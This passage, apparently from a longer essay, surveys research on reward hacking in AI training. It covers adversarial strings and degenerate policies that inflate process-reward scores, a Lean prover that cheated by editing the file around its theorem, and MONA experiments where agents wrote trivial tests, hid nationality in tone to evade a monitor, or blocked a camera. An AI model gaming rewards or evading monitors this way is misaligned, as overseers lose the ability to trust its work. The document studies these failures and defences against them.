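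In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how far this can go with process reward models for mathematics that give scores from 0 to 1. They tested models from the Skywork and Qwen families by editing solutions, searching for text that raises a flawed solution's score, and training a policy on the scores alone.

Harmless edits, such as rewording a step or making it longer, changed nearly all scores by less than 0.1. Harmful edits had uneven effects. Changing the numbers in the question while leaving the solution alone lowered the Qwen score by 0.85 on average and the Skywork score by 0.45. Adding an unfounded assumption to the reasoning lowered them by 0.78 and 0.15. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, the scores fell by only 0.32 and 0.20. They say Skywork reliably catches such mismatches, which is hard to reconcile with its small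 average drop.

In the second test, an algorithm searched for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when added to them. With the smallest scorer (1.5 billion parameters), their average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the average for eight solutions to other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack was much less effective on a Skywork scorer with 7 billion parameters and failed on the Qwen scorer.

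But the Qwen scorer did no better once a policy trained against it. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model on AIME problems, with no reward for right answers. With the small Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the "Thank you." replies that PURE's scorer rewarded, this sentence contains no error for the scorer to penalize.

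To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so that share came from style. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, given how few answers were right. Rewording had barely affected ordinary solutions, so training had apparently introduced turns of phrase that the earlier edits did not test.

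Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such scorers detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong for the Qwen scorer, whose scores changed sharply when numbers were altered. The policy was also too weak to solve many AIME problems under any reward. But the experiment shows that a score can approach its maximum while the work remains worthless.

The natural response is to use a better judge, such as a general reasoning model. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining scorers that have different weaknesses, and testing each scorer by training a policy against it before relying on it. But a designer can run that test only on problems with known answers, and has to hope that the scorer is equally robust on problems without them.

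### Translating the step for a machine

In mathematics, a designer can replace the judge with a proof checker such as Lean. The learner writes its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every inference follows from the rules, so fluent prose does not increase the reward. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author intended.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is closed and bounded. The set must also contain at least one point, but an informal statement of the theorem may leave this out. A formal statement without that condition is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum.

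Another mistake in the formal statement would make the theorem trivial. The theorem should be that some single point x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the formal version lets x depend on y, it can be proved in one line by choosing x = y. A learner rewarded for any accepted proof would get full reward for that line, much as the robot did for closing an empty drawer. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements from a leading translation system differed in meaning from the originals.

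In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent could revise its translations using Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the final versions as well-formed, but two judge models considered only 57.7% faithful to the original statements. Human reviewers agreed with 54 of the judges' 67 rejections. The error messages helped the agent produce many more well-formed statements, but nearly half of that gain came from statements judged unfaithful.

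This problem is shrinking quickly. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced translations that it accepted as correct for 21% of the statements. When it judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83%. A closer review of the 54 translations it rejected found only 4 real errors, so most of those rejections were mistaken.

Faithful translation matters most when a step is wrong, but a translator may correct the mistake that a checker should catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions didn't match. Lean rejected the faithful translation, so the system kept revising until it had repaired the student's error.

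The best defence is to settle the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, takes this approach. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each statement. Contributors also prove simple facts about new definitions to check that the definitions behave as expected. Automated provers then regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, and a surprisingly easy success usually exposes a mistranslation. The project has corrected 291 statements so far. When OpenAI proved blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, its Lean proof used a statement already in this collection, so the prover could not choose an easier one.

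A model can cheat without changing the theorem statement if it can edit the rest of the file. In the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the reward check confirmed that Lean accepted the file and that the theorem's wording had not changed. The model learned to cheat by adding its own commands and definitions around the theorem. The developers then wrote a stricter check of the whole file's structure and resumed training from an earlier point, and the cheating largely disappeared.

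If the theorem has been vetted and the whole proof is soundly checked, the lemmas don't have to mean what the accompanying prose claims, because a useless or mistranslated lemma cannot make Lean accept a false conclusion. Their content matters again if the designer rewards lemmas separately, because a learner can keep earning reward by proving trivial ones. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it was worth proving. It is even less help with a research direction, which has no formal statement to prove. Lean also could not fully check the Lean-specified stages for software agents, since a model still had to judge many of their conditions.

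### Training a checker and checking it

Lean can also supply labels for a checker that reads ordinary prose. In *LeanPRM*, a model wrote each proof step in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. Steps before the first failure were labeled "correct" and the rest "incorrect". This produced about 152,000 labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

Problems in translating proofs into Lean also affect the labels. In an audit of the unfiltered data, another model found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect. The researchers therefore removed failures that seemed to come from the Lean code alone. Even in the two largest classes of failure they kept, the auditing model considered 26 of 60 rejected steps sound.

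The labels were still useful. A small checker trained on them reached 66.4% balanced accuracy in judging olympiad-level proofs, compared with 57.0% for the same model trained on the human labels of PRM800K. The human labels gave better results on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. When the Lean-trained checker had to pick one of 16 olympiad proofs, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. This checker is therefore far from a safe reward.

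A more ambitious attempt comes from DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a *verifier* that reads a proof, describes its faults and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound with minor gaps, and 0 means fatally flawed. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned

1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score. An answer in the wrong format earned nothing.

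The verifier can exploit this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing a fault that isn't there. To prevent this, the researchers added *meta-verification*. Experts rated the verifier's written analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from these ratings to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training, so the improvement may partly reflect analyses that are more persuasive rather than more accurate.

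The proof-writing model then trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × quality of the self-assessment

where s is now the verifier's score and s′ is the model's score for itself. If its analysis gets the highest quality rating, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
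|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw therefore earns a higher reward than denying it, as long as the verifier is more likely than not to find the flaw. A correct proof still earns far more than an admission of failure.

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each new proof and used meta-verification to check the faults they reported. If enough analyses gave the lowest score for confirmed reasons, the proof received that score. If meta-verification confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

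Running a weak checker many times makes it much more reliable, provided its errors are independent. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a fault, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 will detect it. Repetition doesn't help with kinds of fault that the checker can never detect.

For the hardest competition problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it reached a limit. Human experts graded the results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. These grades are much better evidence than the verifier's own scores, because the experts played no part in the search for proofs. They show that a policy can train against a learned judge of proofs and get better at mathematics, but not how much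 of the improvement came from meta-verification.

A successor, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), trains a verifier with a reward for agreeing with an expert's analysis, and a meta-verifier judges the agreement. Its final system accepts a proof only if all eight checks accept it, and it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. But requiring every check to accept also means rejecting more correct proofs. If each check independently rejects 5% of correct proofs, the eight together will reject 34% of them.

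The meta-verifier may need a checker too, and so on without end. Shao and colleagues reply that the task gets easier at each level, because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. People can therefore provide reliable labels at the top level even when they would struggle to find the faults themselves. This works for proofs because a reader can inspect the place where a fault occurs, but a poor research direction may have no specific faulty line.

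### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

When nobody can check a step, an overseer can still judge whether it seems like a good idea. Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, a research organisation developing an AI research assistant, argued in 2022 for building AI on such judgements. They wanted designers to break long tasks into pieces that people understand and to supervise each piece directly. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed.

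They gave two reasons for supervising the process. It works for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where outcome data are hard or impossible to get, and it avoids training a system to make an imperfect measure of success look good. The second benefit disappears if the designer adds step rewards but still lets later rewards influence earlier steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The system then learns to take steps that the overseer rates highly and that also set up a high reward later.

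Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that influence. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner chooses each action to maximise the return, later rewards included. With MONA, it chooses its action at time t to maximise only

rₜ + fₜ

where rₜ is the immediate reward and fₜ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The learner can still take the first step of a long plan, but only because the overseer expects the step to be useful. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even if that policy cheats. MONA deliberately changes which policy is best.

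MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA learner has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the forecast. In their causal analysis, a learner has an incentive to control something only if its action can affect a reward in its objective through that thing, and MONA's objective contains no later rewards.

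They tested this in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests and then a poor program that passed them. The model earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

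In the second environment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

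The third was a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the attempt. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole and then push in the first. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that optimised over more moves were more likely to block the camera.

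The forecast must not depend on what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers tried replacing it with the decision of a fixed copy of the model. The learner soon found a tone that influenced the copy's decisions, and it went back to secretly using nationality. Scoring steps by sampled continuations would therefore defeat the purpose of MONA, however well that method works in mathematics.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The learner also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, so the weaknesses of judges remain. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single misleading step is usually easier to detect than a scheme spread over several, and advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

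There is little evidence so far on how well this works with an imperfect, learned overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) first confirmed from the original team's published data that a neural network cheated in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and never after training with MONA. Heath then replaced the exact forecasts with ones from simple trained classifiers. His best agent never cheated, but it completed the task properly in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% with exact forecasts. It had trained for 1,536 moves, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this result provides almost no evidence about safety.

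The most serious objection to MONA is that an overseer who cannot foresee the value of a good step will not reward it. Suppose a research system can choose among three directions:

| Direction | True worth | Measured result | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original and good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Produces false but impressive results | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Training on results leads to the third direction, training on forecasts leads to the first, and neither leads to the second. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and doubt that MONA could have taught AlphaGo its fifth-line move, which surprised the best human players. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, giving up such moves would weaken play and bring no benefit. Accepting this drawback is more attractive when a high score might mean that the learner has exploited a flaw in the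 measure.

The overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the learner, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. If the overseer's forecasts of each step's value equal the true values under some expert's policy, MONA's policy is at least as good as the expert's, and perfect forecasts would make it optimal. A designer can also spend more on the forecasts, for instance by commissioning research or setting up a prediction market. Letting the learner explain its idea would help the overseer recognise an original step, but would also give the learner more opportunity to persuade the overseer. Counting rewards from the next few steps is a compromise that allows some surprising strategies and some multi-step cheating.

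Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. Developers may also be reluctant to adopt it later, because it lowers a score they can measure while preventing harm they may not be able to see. Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected this pressure to favor measurable results, and admitted that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure. They hoped that a system built from understandable parts would reject changes that made the parts harder to understand. A commenter on their essay asked why the people running such a system would impose that rule when breaking it would improve their results.
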